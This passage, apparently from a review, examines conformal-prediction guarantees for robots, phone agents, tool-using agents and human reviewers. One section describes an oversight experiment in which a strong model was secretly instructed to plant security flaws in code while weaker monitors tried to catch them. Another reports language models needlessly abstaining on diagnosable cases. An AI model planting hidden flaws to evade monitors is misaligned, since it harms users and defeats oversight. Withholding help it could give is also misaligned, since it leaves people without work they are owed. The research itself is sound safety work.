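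"Alignment" in Dong and Shinnou's title has a narrower meaning than in AI safety. On the multiple-choice test, an answer is "aligned" if it picks the correct option. On TriviaQA, it is aligned if its automatically measured similarity to a reference answer is at least 0.6. Two very similar sentences can still disagree on the point that matters, as with "this drug is safe in pregnancy" and "this drug is unsafe in pregnancy".

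Their guarantee limits how often the model's answers fail to match the reference. It doesn't cover whether the model follows its developers' intentions, or whether a matching answer could hurt someone. The same calculation would work with doctors' ratings of each answer's likely harm as labels, and the guarantee would then limit harm as those doctors judged it.

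## Does a guarantee about predictions carry over to actions?

A prediction about one X-ray has no effect on the next X-ray. Robots and AI agents carry out tasks through a series of actions, which raises two problems that don't arise with a single prediction.

Errors accumulate over the steps of a task. If each of 50 steps has a 1% chance of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The chance is lower if errors tend to fall in the same tasks, but without independence it can be as high as 50%.

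A system that acts on its predictions also changes the cases it meets next. Suppose engineers calibrate a car's prediction margins on recordings of people crossing the road in front of it at low speed, and the margins are small enough for the car to drive faster. People behave differently in front of a faster car, so the recordings no longer represent what the car will meet. A new scanner or a change of season can also shift the data, but here the system causes the shift itself, and causes it again whenever its behaviour changes.

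### Keeping clear of predicted paths

The robot warning systems described earlier only raise an alarm. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, use conformal prediction to steer:

1. Train a network to predict where each pedestrian will be at each future step.
2. For every calibration path, record the distance between the predicted and actual positions at each step.
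3. Divide the permitted failure probability δ by the number of steps T, and compute a conformal threshold at error level δ/T for each step. The threshold is the radius of a circle around the predicted position.
4. Plan a route that keeps a safe distance from every circle, and replan at each step with fresh predictions.

The chance that a pedestrian leaves at least one of the T circles is at most T × δ/T = δ, whether or not the errors are independent. The robot therefore keeps its distance for the whole trip with probability at least 1−δ, as long as the planner can always find a route that meets the constraint.

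Dividing a 1% error level evenly over 50 steps leaves 0.02% per step, which requires at least 4,999 calibration paths. Scoring each path by its largest error at any step reduces the requirement to 99 paths. However, the robot then has the same margin at every step, which is wider than necessary where prediction is easy.

All the tests used simulated pedestrians. The first used 2,000 calibration paths and required at least a 95% chance that a path would stay inside all its circles over 20 steps. Of 500 test paths, 498 (99.6%) did. In the second, a car crossing a junction with four pedestrians in the driving simulator CARLA broke the safety constraint in one of 100 runs.

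The theorem does not fully cover the CARLA test. The car planned 60 steps per run, but the researchers divided the error level by only 30 because they had limited calibration data. They also used the smallest margin found for each look-ahead time and relaxed the safety constraint so the planner would always find a route.

A more basic limitation is the assumption that the robot's movements do not affect how pedestrians behave. Lindemann and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail when a robot gets too close to someone. Their tests used pedestrian paths collected in advance, so they could not reveal such a failure.

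### When pedestrians react

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, drop this assumption. Their method starts from a margin that engineers already know to be safe, such as 2 metres. The car drives with that margin while the engineers record how pedestrians respond, then calibrate a new margin on the recordings. Before the car changes its plan, they add an allowance for how pedestrians might react to the change:

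new margin = calibrated margin + β × (size of the change in the car's plan).

β is the most a pedestrian's path can shift per unit of change in the plan. If the calibrated margin is 1.2 metres, β is 0.5 and the plan changes by 0.4 units, the new margin is 1.4 metres. The car then follows the new plan, and the process repeats.

The guarantee applies to each episode and holds with a chosen confidence over the recordings. For a 5% failure limit and 90% confidence, the engineers need more than 460 new runs after every update. They must also know β, which exists only if pedestrians' movements vary smoothly with the car's. A person who waits for a car at 30 km/h but steps out in front of one at 29 km/h would break this assumption.

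*Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes a simpler loop, in which a robot drives, records and recalibrates until the margins stop changing. Under assumptions that ensure the margins settle, its safety guarantee holds once they have, but doesn't cover earlier runs. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends the idea of an allowance for each update to teams of robots. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) adds a safe fallback controller for situations unlike the calibration data.

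### Robots that ask for help

Instructions can be ambiguous too. If someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, the wrong choice could start a fire. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed a system called KnowNo for such cases. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability, and a conformal threshold determines which options enter the prediction set. If the set has one member, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

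For tasks with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on whole tasks, giving each one a single score based on the lowest probability that the model gave to the correct option at any step. If the correct options in a three-step task had probabilities of 0.80, 0.35 and 0.90, the task's score depends only on the 0.35. With probability at least 1−ε, where ε is the permitted failure rate, the resulting threshold includes the correct option at every step of a new task, however many steps it has.

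This also handles the distribution shift that the robot's own actions cause. The calibration tasks contain the situations the robot meets when every earlier step was correct. Until its first mistake, the robot meets the same kind of situations. The task counts as a failure after that mistake, so any later shift does not affect the guarantee.

The researchers calibrated on 400 scenarios, which took about four hours to label for tasks with several steps. They set the threshold so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of calibration sets, not just on average. These are the results on real robots:

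| Test | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Steps with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting food, never asking | none | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen tasks, never asking | none | 62% | 51% | 0% |

The robot asked for help at least once in 92% of the food-sorting trials. With a comparison method that adds up the model's uncalibrated probabilities, the robot had to ask for help in every trial to reach the same rate of correct plans.

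In the kitchen, KnowNo completed 76% of tasks against a target of 85%. The guarantee covers the choice of plan and assumes the robot can carry it out, so it does not cover failures such as dropped objects. It also assumes that the robot has an accurate description of its surroundings and that the person always chooses correctly.

The language models in these tests are now old, but the guarantee does not depend on the model's quality. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two options, KnowNo still reached its target rate of correct plans by asking for help 86% of the time.

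### Harmful taps on a phone

AI agents can also operate a phone, where a single tap can send money or delete files. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, describe a safety layer for such agents, published in April 2026. It checks each action before the phone carries it out:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as tapping "Send".
2. A second model, the Guardian, scores the risk of that action from 0 to 1, given the screen and the user's original goal.
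3. If the score is no higher than a threshold τ, the phone executes the action.
4. Otherwise a third model, the Diagnostician, decides whether to stop, ask the user to confirm, or have the agent reconsider.

CORA sets τ by conformal risk control. If actions are exchangeable, this ensures that the probability of a new action being both harmful and executed is at most α. This limit is a share of all proposed actions, including the ones CORA blocks. The paper says that a user who sets α to 1% can expect no more than 1% of autonomous actions to be harmful, but the method does not ensure this.

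Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 actions, and CORA executes 200, of which 10 are harmful. Those 10 are 1% of the proposed actions, so CORA stays within its limit, but they are 5% of the actions it executed. The same gap arises when a model answers only if its prediction set has one label.

If the system executes nearly everything, harmful executed steps make up a similar share of all steps and of executed steps. In one test with a 5% limit, CORA executed 90% of 1,075 steps. Harmful executed steps were 2.4% of all steps, which works out to 2.7% of executed steps. The gap grows as the Guardian blocks more steps, so the more cautious the system is, the weaker the assurance about the actions it takes.

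When Feng and colleagues examined the Diagnostician's contribution, harmful executed steps also exceeded the limit, reaching 5.7% at the calibrated threshold. The share of steps executed was higher too, at 93%, which suggests that the Diagnostician let through some actions that the Guardian had blocked. The conformal calculation does not cover those decisions.

The comparison with other agents is hard to interpret. On 150 tasks designed to provoke harm, the reported "goal achievement rate" was 80% for CORA and 44% for the phone agent AutoGLM alone. But the appendix defines this rate as the share of steps executed, so it doesn't measure whether the agent achieved its goal. Harmful executed steps were 4.4% of all steps with CORA and 3.6% with AutoGLM alone. Some of the figures also contradict the paper's definitions. For GPT-5, harmful executed steps are reported as 0.34% of executed steps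 but 0.40% of all steps. The first share can't be lower than the second, because there can't be more executed steps than total steps.

CORA's training data comes from running existing agents on a sandboxed phone and labelling each step as harmful or harmless. Each episode stays within a single split of the data, which keeps near-copies of calibration steps out of the test set. The steps are still not exchangeable, because each depends on the one before. When CORA blocks an action, it also changes which screens the agent sees next.

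The limit applies to each step, so it doesn't stop errors from accumulating over a task. A 5% limit allows an average of one harmful action per 20 the agent proposes, and many phone tasks take 20 taps.

### Scoring a whole run, or a whole policy

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, calibrate on complete runs of an agent that looks up documents and uses software tools. Each step gets a risk score S between 0 and 1, and the score for the run is

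1 − (1−S₁)(1−S₂)…(1−S_T).

Steps with scores of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05 give a run score of 1 − 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95, or about 0.32. The system accepts runs that score below a threshold and withholds the rest or passes them to a person. A calibration run counts as a failure if any of its steps failed an audit, so the guarantee covers errors such as a wrong document or a faulty tool result, even when the final answer looks fine.

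Only whole runs need to be exchangeable, so the steps within a run can depend on one another in any way. As with KnowNo, calibrating on whole runs prevents errors from accumulating beyond the limit. But each run counts as only one calibration case, so a 1% limit requires at least 99 audited runs, however many steps they contain.

ToolChain-CRC counts a loss when a run is accepted but fails. Like CORA, it limits these losses as a share of all runs, not of accepted runs. Its experiments used synthetic failures, questions with known supporting passages, scripted checks and a live agent benchmark.

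*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding whether to use a policy at all. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions, and here the system controls an industrial process such as papermaking. The method limits the chance that a policy is both deployed and unsafe, where "unsafe" means failing in more than 5% of specified stress scenarios. When the result is unclear, a conventional controller takes over.

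In a simulation with 500 calibration policies and a 10% limit, 4.4% of the deployed policies were unsafe. This rate describes a population of policies, not the failure rate of any one policy, which engineers can estimate with the binomial interval discussed earlier. The policies also have to be exchangeable, and an engineer who submits only the best of many attempts breaks that condition.

### Staying close to a safe policy

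An agent cannot calibrate on a new behaviour without first trying it. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using data from an older policy known to be safe. The method limits how much more often the new policy can take an action than the safe policy does.

In this made-up example, a system answers medical questions in one of three ways. The safe policy nearly always gives cautious answers, while the new policy gives speculative ones most often. The method caps the new policy's probability for each kind of answer at five times the safe policy's, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%.

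| Type of answer | Chance of harm | Safe policy | New policy | New policy, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.5% | 90% | 20% | 36% |
| Detailed | 2% | 9% | 30% | 55% |
| Speculative | 20% | 1% | 50% | 9% |
| Average harm | | 0.8% | 10.7% | 3.1% |

A very low cap restores the safe policy, and a very high cap leaves the new policy unchanged. Any action that the safe policy never takes is ruled out, whatever the cap.

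The chances of harm are unknown, so the system estimates them by reweighting the safe policy's records. The capped policy gives speculative answers about nine times as often as the safe one, so each record of a speculative answer counts about nine times. The method starts from the safest setting, makes a conservative allowance for the new case, and raises the cap only as long as every setting passes. Choosing the highest cap that looks acceptable would favour harm estimates that are low by chance.

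The guarantee limits the expected loss of each action. It accounts for the shift that a change of policy causes, because the agent knows exactly how its own probabilities have changed. The agent does not know how the world will respond, and the method assumes that the environment stays the same. That assumption would fail if, for example, pedestrians learned that a car had become more aggressive and changed their behavior.

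Prinster and colleagues tested their methods on medical question answering, on choosing which data to collect, and on designing biological molecules. In molecule design, a moderate risk limit sometimes improved the results, because the system wasted fewer attempts on designs that could not be made. The loss in that task was a failed experiment, which costs money but can be repeated.

### Adjusting caution after each outcome

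Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, need no calibration set and no assumption about how the world reacts. They apply the idea behind the adaptive rule of Gibbs and Candès, from the section on changing conditions, to actions instead of prediction sets. A single setting λ determines how aggressively the system acts, and after each action the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1:

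λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ε − ℓₜ).

Here ε is the target for the average loss and η is the step size. A large loss makes the system more cautious, and a small one makes it slightly bolder. If λ_safe is a setting cautious enough to keep the average loss within the target after at most K steps, then for any sequence of events from step K onwards

average loss over t steps ≤ ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K)/t.

The K steps account for the time a car needs to brake. If λ starts 1 unit above the safe setting, η is 0.1 and K is 10, the excess is at most 20/t, which falls to one percentage point after 2,000 steps.

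A system that outputs prediction sets always has a safe setting, because it can return every possible answer, but a system that takes actions may not. For example, a car that stops on a motorway can cause a crash. Someone who knows the situation therefore has to establish that a safe enough setting exists.

Lekeufack and colleagues tested a simulated robot that crossed a busy area among pedestrians recorded by a drone. The target was an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person. The robot avoided collisions when the step size was large enough, but when the step size was close to zero, it adapted too slowly and hit people. Meeting this target does not rule out a collision, since a robot that stays four metres away nine times and hits someone the tenth time has an average distance of 3.6 metres.

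### Weak overseers and a stronger agent

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, a paper from May 2026, apply this theory to a problem in AI alignment: how weaker but trusted systems can supervise a stronger one. The strong agent proposes several actions a and gives each a utility U(a). One of the options is a harmless fallback, such as doing nothing. Several overseers then score every option, and the system picks the action with the highest value of

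U(a) − λ × (total difference between the overseers' scores for a and for the fallback).

In this version, a higher λ means more caution. λ rises after each harmful action and falls after each harmless one. At a high enough λ, the system always picks the fallback, so a safe setting exists, provided that the fallback is harmless and at least one overseer scores every other action differently from it.

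The main experiment used 300 real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, with low, medium and high effort. About half the time, the researchers secretly told it to plant a security flaw in the high-effort solution. Ten overseers, all running the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each solution after seeing it with four random files from the project. The low-effort solution was the fallback. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

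| Target for planted flaws | Solutions with a flaw, of 300 | Problems solved, of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the fallback | 0 | 36 |
| 1% | 4 | 39 |
| 5% | 15 | 43 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 25% | 63 | 59 |
| No oversight | 165 | 87 |

The share of flawed solutions stayed close to the target for targets up to 10% and was somewhat below the 25% target. But at the 5% target, the system solved only seven more problems than the fallback and accepted 15 planted flaws, a trade few software companies would make.

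Meeting the target is also weak evidence that the overseers are good. The theorem would hold for overseers that gave random scores, as long as those scores differed between the fallback and the other options. Overman and Bayati found that a single overseer was enough to track the target. With better overseers, the system solves more problems because it can block flawed solutions without also blocking good ones.

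The controller needs feedback after each choice on whether the solution contained a flaw. The researchers could provide it because they had planted the flaws. A company might find out months later or never. If it had a test that reliably revealed flaws, it could run the test before using the solution. Overman and Bayati prove that a limited delay in feedback, or random errors that average out to zero, only slow the method down. But a judge that consistently misses harm can keep the true rate of harm above the target permanently.

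In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a text adventure from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that tracks unethical choices. With a 10% target, the violation rate over 100 steps was 10.9% and the average reward was 49, compared with 21.5% and 54 without oversight. With a 5% target, the violation rate was 6.2%. Both rates exceeded their targets, which the formula allows in a short run. If full caution required λ = 1, the formula would allow a rate up to 11 percentage points above the target after 100 steps with the step size used.

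### Harm that cannot be undone

None of these methods has a separate limit for irreversible harm. What they count as a failure varies, as does the unit to which the limit applies:

| Method | The limit applies to | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Lindemann and colleagues | One trip | Any breach of the safe distance |
| KnowNo | One task | Any task without a correct plan |
| CORA | One proposed action | Any executed action labelled harmful |
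| Conformal Policy Control | One action | A loss that the user defines |
| ToolChain-CRC | One run | Any failed step in an accepted run |
| Conformal decision theory | The average over a long period | A loss that the user defines |

Feng and colleagues motivate CORA with irreversible actions such as payments, and their 150 harmful tasks have three levels of risk. But the calibration uses only the yes-or-no label, so a mistaken payment counts the same as a changed setting.

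KnowNo's guarantee limits how often tasks fail, including failures that do no damage. If the prediction set contains several plans, all wrong, the person stops the robot and nothing is damaged. Damage is likely only when the set contains only one plan and it is wrong. The rate of dangerous failures may therefore be well below the stated limit.

The timing of the check also matters. CORA blocks an action before it happens. ToolChain-CRC makes its main decision after the run is complete, when a tool may already have sent an email or deleted a file. Its alarm can interrupt a run earlier, but the limit on accepted failures does not depend on the alarm going off in time.

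Guarantees about long-run averages are the least suitable for irreversible harm. Over 10,000 actions, a 5% target permits about 500 full losses, and one that destroys a company's database adds only 0.01 percentage points to the average. As in the flood example, the controller becomes stricter only after harm has occurred, and it loosens during periods without harm. With the settings used for the software problems and a 5% target, 19 harmless choices cancel the tightening that follows a planted flaw.

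If the target is set to zero, λ can only rise. By the formula, the total number of harmful actions is then at most (λ_safe − λ₀)/η + 1, where λ₀ is the starting value. If λ starts 1 below λ_safe and the step size η is 0.1, the system could take up to 11 harmful actions before it is cautious enough. Only a system that starts at full caution avoids them, and with a target of zero it would always use the fallback. Overman and Bayati say that their method is less suited to very rare catastrophes and should complement the monitoring of individual actions.

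A developer could instead set a stricter limit for actions that cannot be undone. The type of action is known before the agent takes it, so the system can use one threshold for scrolling and another for payments or deletions, as in Mondrian conformal prediction. To keep the harmful deletions an agent executes to 0.1% of the deletions it proposes, conformal risk control would need at least 999 labelled proposals. The developer would have to collect them in a sandbox, where a wrong deletion does no damage, and the agent would have to behave there as it does on a real phone.

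## Do people and fallback systems make good use of sets and abstentions?

When a model abstains or returns several possible answers, a person or another system has to make the final decision. This prevents harm only if that decision is better than the one the model would have made. A person has to notice the warning, have time to act on it, and be right about cases that are hard for the model. Statistical guarantees usually don't cover these steps. The guarantee for the robot system KnowNo, for example, relies on the assumption that the person it asks always chooses correctly.

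### The error rate of the whole system

Suppose a model answers 80% of cases and errs on 2% of those. It passes the other 20% to a reviewer, who errs on 15% of them. The overall error rate is

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 15% = 1.6% + 3% = 4.6%.

This is more than twice the selective risk of 2%, and about two-thirds of the errors are the reviewer's. Whether deferral is worthwhile depends on how the model would have done on the cases it passed on:

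| Model's error rate on the passed cases | Overall error, model alone | Overall error, with reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| 15% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 30% | 7.6% | 4.6% |

Deferral makes this system worse than the model alone if the model would have erred on fewer than 15% of the cases passed to the reviewer. That can happen even when the model has correctly picked out its hardest cases. In the first row, for example, its error rate on those cases is five times as high as on the rest. The reviewer's average accuracy isn't enough to show whether deferral helps, because someone who errs on 5% of all cases may err on 15% of the hard ones. If some errors do more harm than others, the comparison has to use average harm instead of error rates.

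Deferral also introduces some errors while correcting others. In the last row, the model defers 200 of every 1,000 cases to the reviewer and would have got 60 of them wrong. If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the reviewer corrects 51 of those 60 but gets 21 of the other 140 wrong. Errors on the deferred cases fall from 60 to 30, but 21 of the 30 people who get a wrong answer would have got a right one from the model.

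### Learning to defer

With a plain confidence threshold, the reviewer gets the cases the model is least sure about. Learning to defer instead selects the cases on which the expert is likely to do better than the model. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, cite a 2017 method by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel and a 2020 method by Mozannar and Sontag. Training requires cases with both the correct answer and the expert's own answer. The best rule hands over an input x when

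P(expert is right | x) > P(model is right | x),

or, if the expert's time is costly, when the difference is larger than that cost. Chow's rule is the special case in which abstaining costs the same for every input.

In this made-up example, an expert has time for 200 of 1,000 scans:

| Type of scan | Number | Model's error rate | Expert's error rate | Confidence threshold | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
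| Clear | 700 | 1% | 2% | keep | keep |
| Badly blurred | 100 | 40% | 50% | hand over | keep |
| Rare disease | 100 | 30% | 5% | hand over | hand over |
| Unusual anatomy | 100 | 10% | 1% | keep | hand over |

The model alone would make 87 errors. The threshold reduces this to 72, and the learned rule reduces it to 53. The threshold wastes half of the expert's time on blurred scans that the expert reads even less accurately than the model does.

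Bondi and colleagues used a compromise between the two approaches to find animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Their system hands an image to a person when the model's score falls between two limits. They chose the limits to maximize combined accuracy on images with recorded human labels, subject to a cap on the share handed over. Individual people were right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%. A perfect hand-over rule would have reached 99.4%, because both were wrong on the other 0.6% of images. If their mistakes had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on only about 0.1%, so people and the model tended to fail on the same images.

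A learned rule also depends on the expert it was trained on, so it may work poorly for a new reviewer. Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, use conformal sets to choose which of several experts to rely on for each image. They tested this in simulation, using labels people had already given, which assumes that people would make the same decisions if they knew a model was involved.

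### How people respond to an abstention

Bondi and colleagues tested this assumption with 80 images that the model had deferred to people. Each participant saw 20 with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with its prediction, and 20 with both. Telling people that the model had deferred, without revealing its prediction, significantly improved their accuracy. The researchers had chosen images on which the prediction was right only half the time, so seeing it helped little.

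Clinicians reacted less well to abstentions. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, ran a preregistered study with 259 clinicians, using written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician decided whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible, and which treatments to give. The first three cases came without AI. In the next six, a model gave a score for each condition, and half of the clinicians had a version that hid unreliable scores behind the message "the model defers to you". The researchers picked the scores to hide themselves, choosing 28 that were right only 10% of the time on average. These are the results for the conditions with unreliable scores:

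| | Clinician alone | Unreliable score shown | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated when treatment was not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Not treated when treatment was needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Abstaining removed nearly all the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. The overall drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. Missed treatments are the more worrying error, since untreated pneumonia is usually worse than an unneeded course of antibiotics.

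Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the model's abstention on a condition as a sign that the patient did not have it, even though all of them had passed a check on what the abstention message meant. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 points among those who had. Experience may therefore help, but the two groups also differed in age, sex and profession. The study was an online survey, and clinicians may be more careful with real patients.

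System designers therefore can't just use a reviewer's unaided error rate to calculate the overall error rate. In the earlier example, if learning that the model had abstained raised the reviewer's error rate from 15% to 20%, the overall error rate would rise from 4.6% to 5.6%.

### How people use prediction sets

A system can also give the reviewer a shortlist for each difficult case. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* proposes two guarantees for medical models: a limit on errors among the patients the system acts on, and a coverage target for the sets it gives doctors when it defers. The second guarantee is useful only if the sets help doctors choose.

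Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether prediction sets help people in a preregistered trial with 450 members of the public. Participants named objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, emotions in Reddit comments, or types of name in Wikipedia sentences. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw conformal sets, which had about the same coverage as the three labels but averaged 1.7 to 2.5 labels.

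People were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets on all three tasks, and the differences were statistically significant. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with fixed sets of three labels. But the model's top guess was right 67.2% of the time, so using the model alone would have been more accurate. The model alone would also have been more accurate on the Wikipedia task.

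The sets helped most when they contained a single label, which is when the model was most confident. Even without help, people did worse on the examples that had larger sets, so the same cases were hard for both people and the model. For some kinds of object that the model recognised poorly, people with sets did worse than people without them.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, looked more closely at hard cases. Hullman was one of the authors. They divided 600 people among four displays: no AI, the model's top label, its top ten labels, or a conformal set with a 95% target. Each person labelled 16 ImageNet pictures, choosing from all 1,000 classes. Four pictures were ordinary, and the researchers had degraded the other 12 with blur, snow or frost. These are the accuracy figures for the degraded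 pictures:

| Degraded pictures | Average set size | No AI | Top label | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for the model | 5 or 28 | not stated | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Hard, smaller sets | 30 | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Hard, larger sets | 91 | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

Conformal sets were the worst of the three AI displays on easy pictures and the best on hard ones. But with the largest sets, people did no better than those who had no AI. The sets for hard pictures contained the right label 90% of the time, but people picked it only about half the time. The other two displays also showed the model's softmax outputs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sets.

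One response is to forbid answers outside the set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people and found that they did better when they had to choose from the set than when they could answer outside it. But when the set omits the correct answer, people who would have been right alone are forced to answer wrongly. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) develops a way to limit how often this happens, though this can lower average accuracy. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) starts from the person's own set of answers and combines it with the model's, with a similar safeguard.

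Letting people overrule the model is not a dependable safeguard either. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI gave single answers instead of sets and was right in 75% of trials. People overrode 28% of its correct advice (20.8% of all trials) and 39% of its wrong advice (9.7% of all trials). Their accuracy was therefore at most 64%, compared with 75% if they had always followed the AI. More detailed displays changed how often people followed correct advice but did not help them tell it from wrong advice.

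### When equal coverage helps people unequally

Calibrating separately for each group, the standard remedy for uneven coverage, can make human decisions less equal. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) report a second preregistered trial with 600 people and three new tasks. In one task, participants named the occupation of a person in a photograph, with the photographs grouped by the person's apparent age.

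Equalising coverage required larger sets for the groups that the model classified less accurately. In the photograph task, the largest gap in average set size between age groups rose from 0.75 labels to 3.16. Compared with no help, these sets raised the odds of a correct answer by 37% for photographs of younger people and lowered them by 9% for those of older people, though the decrease was not statistically significant. In all three tasks, separate calibration distributed the benefit more unequally than a single threshold did.

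Cresswell and colleagues recommend aiming for equal set sizes instead. This is risky when a diagnosis is dangerous, because keeping sets small for a group that is hard to classify leaves more of them without the correct diagnosis. If a doctor will order a test for every diagnosis listed, coverage matters more than how easy the list is to choose from.

### What a decision maker needs from a set

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman and colleagues, 2025) compares prediction sets to accurate probabilities as a basis for decisions. Someone who knows the probability of each diagnosis and the harm each mistake would cause can work out which action has the lowest expected harm. A set doesn't provide enough information for this, so there is no single best way to use it.

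A prediction set does not show how probable each label is, and the right decision can depend on those probabilities. The cancer example from the section on abstention assigned a loss of 100 to a missed cancer, 1 to a false alarm and 0.5 to a referral. With those losses, a doctor who sees the set "benign or cancer" should refer the patient if the probability of cancer is 1% but treat for cancer if it is 60%, and the set could be the same in both cases. A set containing only "benign" may also have left out a 3% chance of cancer, which would justify a referral.

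People can use a prediction set in different ways. A very cautious doctor might prepare for the worst diagnosis in the set, however unlikely it is. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two other users: an expert who always recognises the right answer if it is in the set, and a guesser who picks from the set at random. If every set has three labels and coverage is 90%, the expert is right 90% of the time and the guesser 30%. The expert benefits from higher coverage even if the sets grow, while the guesser may be better off with smaller sets that omit the right answer more often.

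Hullman and colleagues also see a conflict between prediction sets and the usual reason for keeping an expert involved, which is that the expert knows things the model does not. Suppose a doctor learns that a patient lives with someone who has tuberculosis. Coverage of 90% over all patients does not guarantee similar coverage for patients with that history, and a set without tuberculosis may be wrong for many of them. The doctor needs to combine the new fact with the model's evidence, but the set does not show how close tuberculosis came to being included.

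Sets can also contain distracting answers. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets for cervical cell images with the labels several experts gave each image. The sets reliably contained the correct class but often included unlikely ones.

### Overload, delay and nowhere to stop

A reviewer's time is limited, and delays grow quickly near the limit. In the simplest model of a queue, with random arrivals and random reviewing times, the average time from arrival to decision is

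1 / (cases the reviewer can handle per hour − cases that arrive per hour).

If a reviewer can handle 12 cases an hour, each case takes an average of 20 minutes to come back when 9 arrive per hour, and an hour when 11 arrive. Above 12, the backlog keeps growing. A fixed confidence threshold doesn't limit the number of abstentions, so a new scanner or a disease outbreak can cause such a jump. A cap like the one Bondi and colleagues used protects the reviewer, but the system then has to answer some doubtful cases itself or leave them waiting. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) instead applies a fixed penalty to each consultation when it chooses between an AI, a radiologist, or both, but that penalty does not reflect how much longer other cases have to wait.

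A car at 100 km/h travels more than 220 metres in the eight seconds a driver might need to take over after a warning. During that time, the car has to drive acceptably in the situation that made the model uncertain. If it can't, the warning has to come earlier, which usually means more false alarms.

Stopping can also be more dangerous than continuing. In a made-up example, a car in poor visibility has a 1 in 5,000 chance of crashing if it drives on and a 1 in 1,000 chance if it stops in a motorway lane, so abstaining makes a crash five times as likely. Stopping on a quiet side street might carry almost no risk, so the risk of abstaining depends on the car's surroundings. As with a human reviewer, the failure rate that matters for a backup controller is its rate in the situations where the main system abstains. If fog impairs both sets of sensors, that rate may be far higher than the controller's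 average.

A model that abstains unnecessarily withholds help it could have given. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) tested language models on psychiatric cases that experts had judged to contain either enough information for a diagnosis or too little. Even when explicitly allowed to abstain, most models diagnosed more than 60% of the cases with too little information. Mistral-3.1-24B was more cautious, but it also declined to diagnose nearly 60% of the cases with enough information. In general, models that made fewer premature diagnoses also abstained more often when they didn't need to.

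How much harm this does depends on who else can help. If the clinic in the first example had no reviewer, and every patient the model abstained on went without a diagnosis, 21.6% of patients would get either a wrong diagnosis or none. If the model instead diagnosed every patient, between 3.6% and 7.6% would get a wrong diagnosis. Abstaining could still be the better policy if a wrong diagnosis does much more harm than a missing one, for example because it leads to dangerous treatment.
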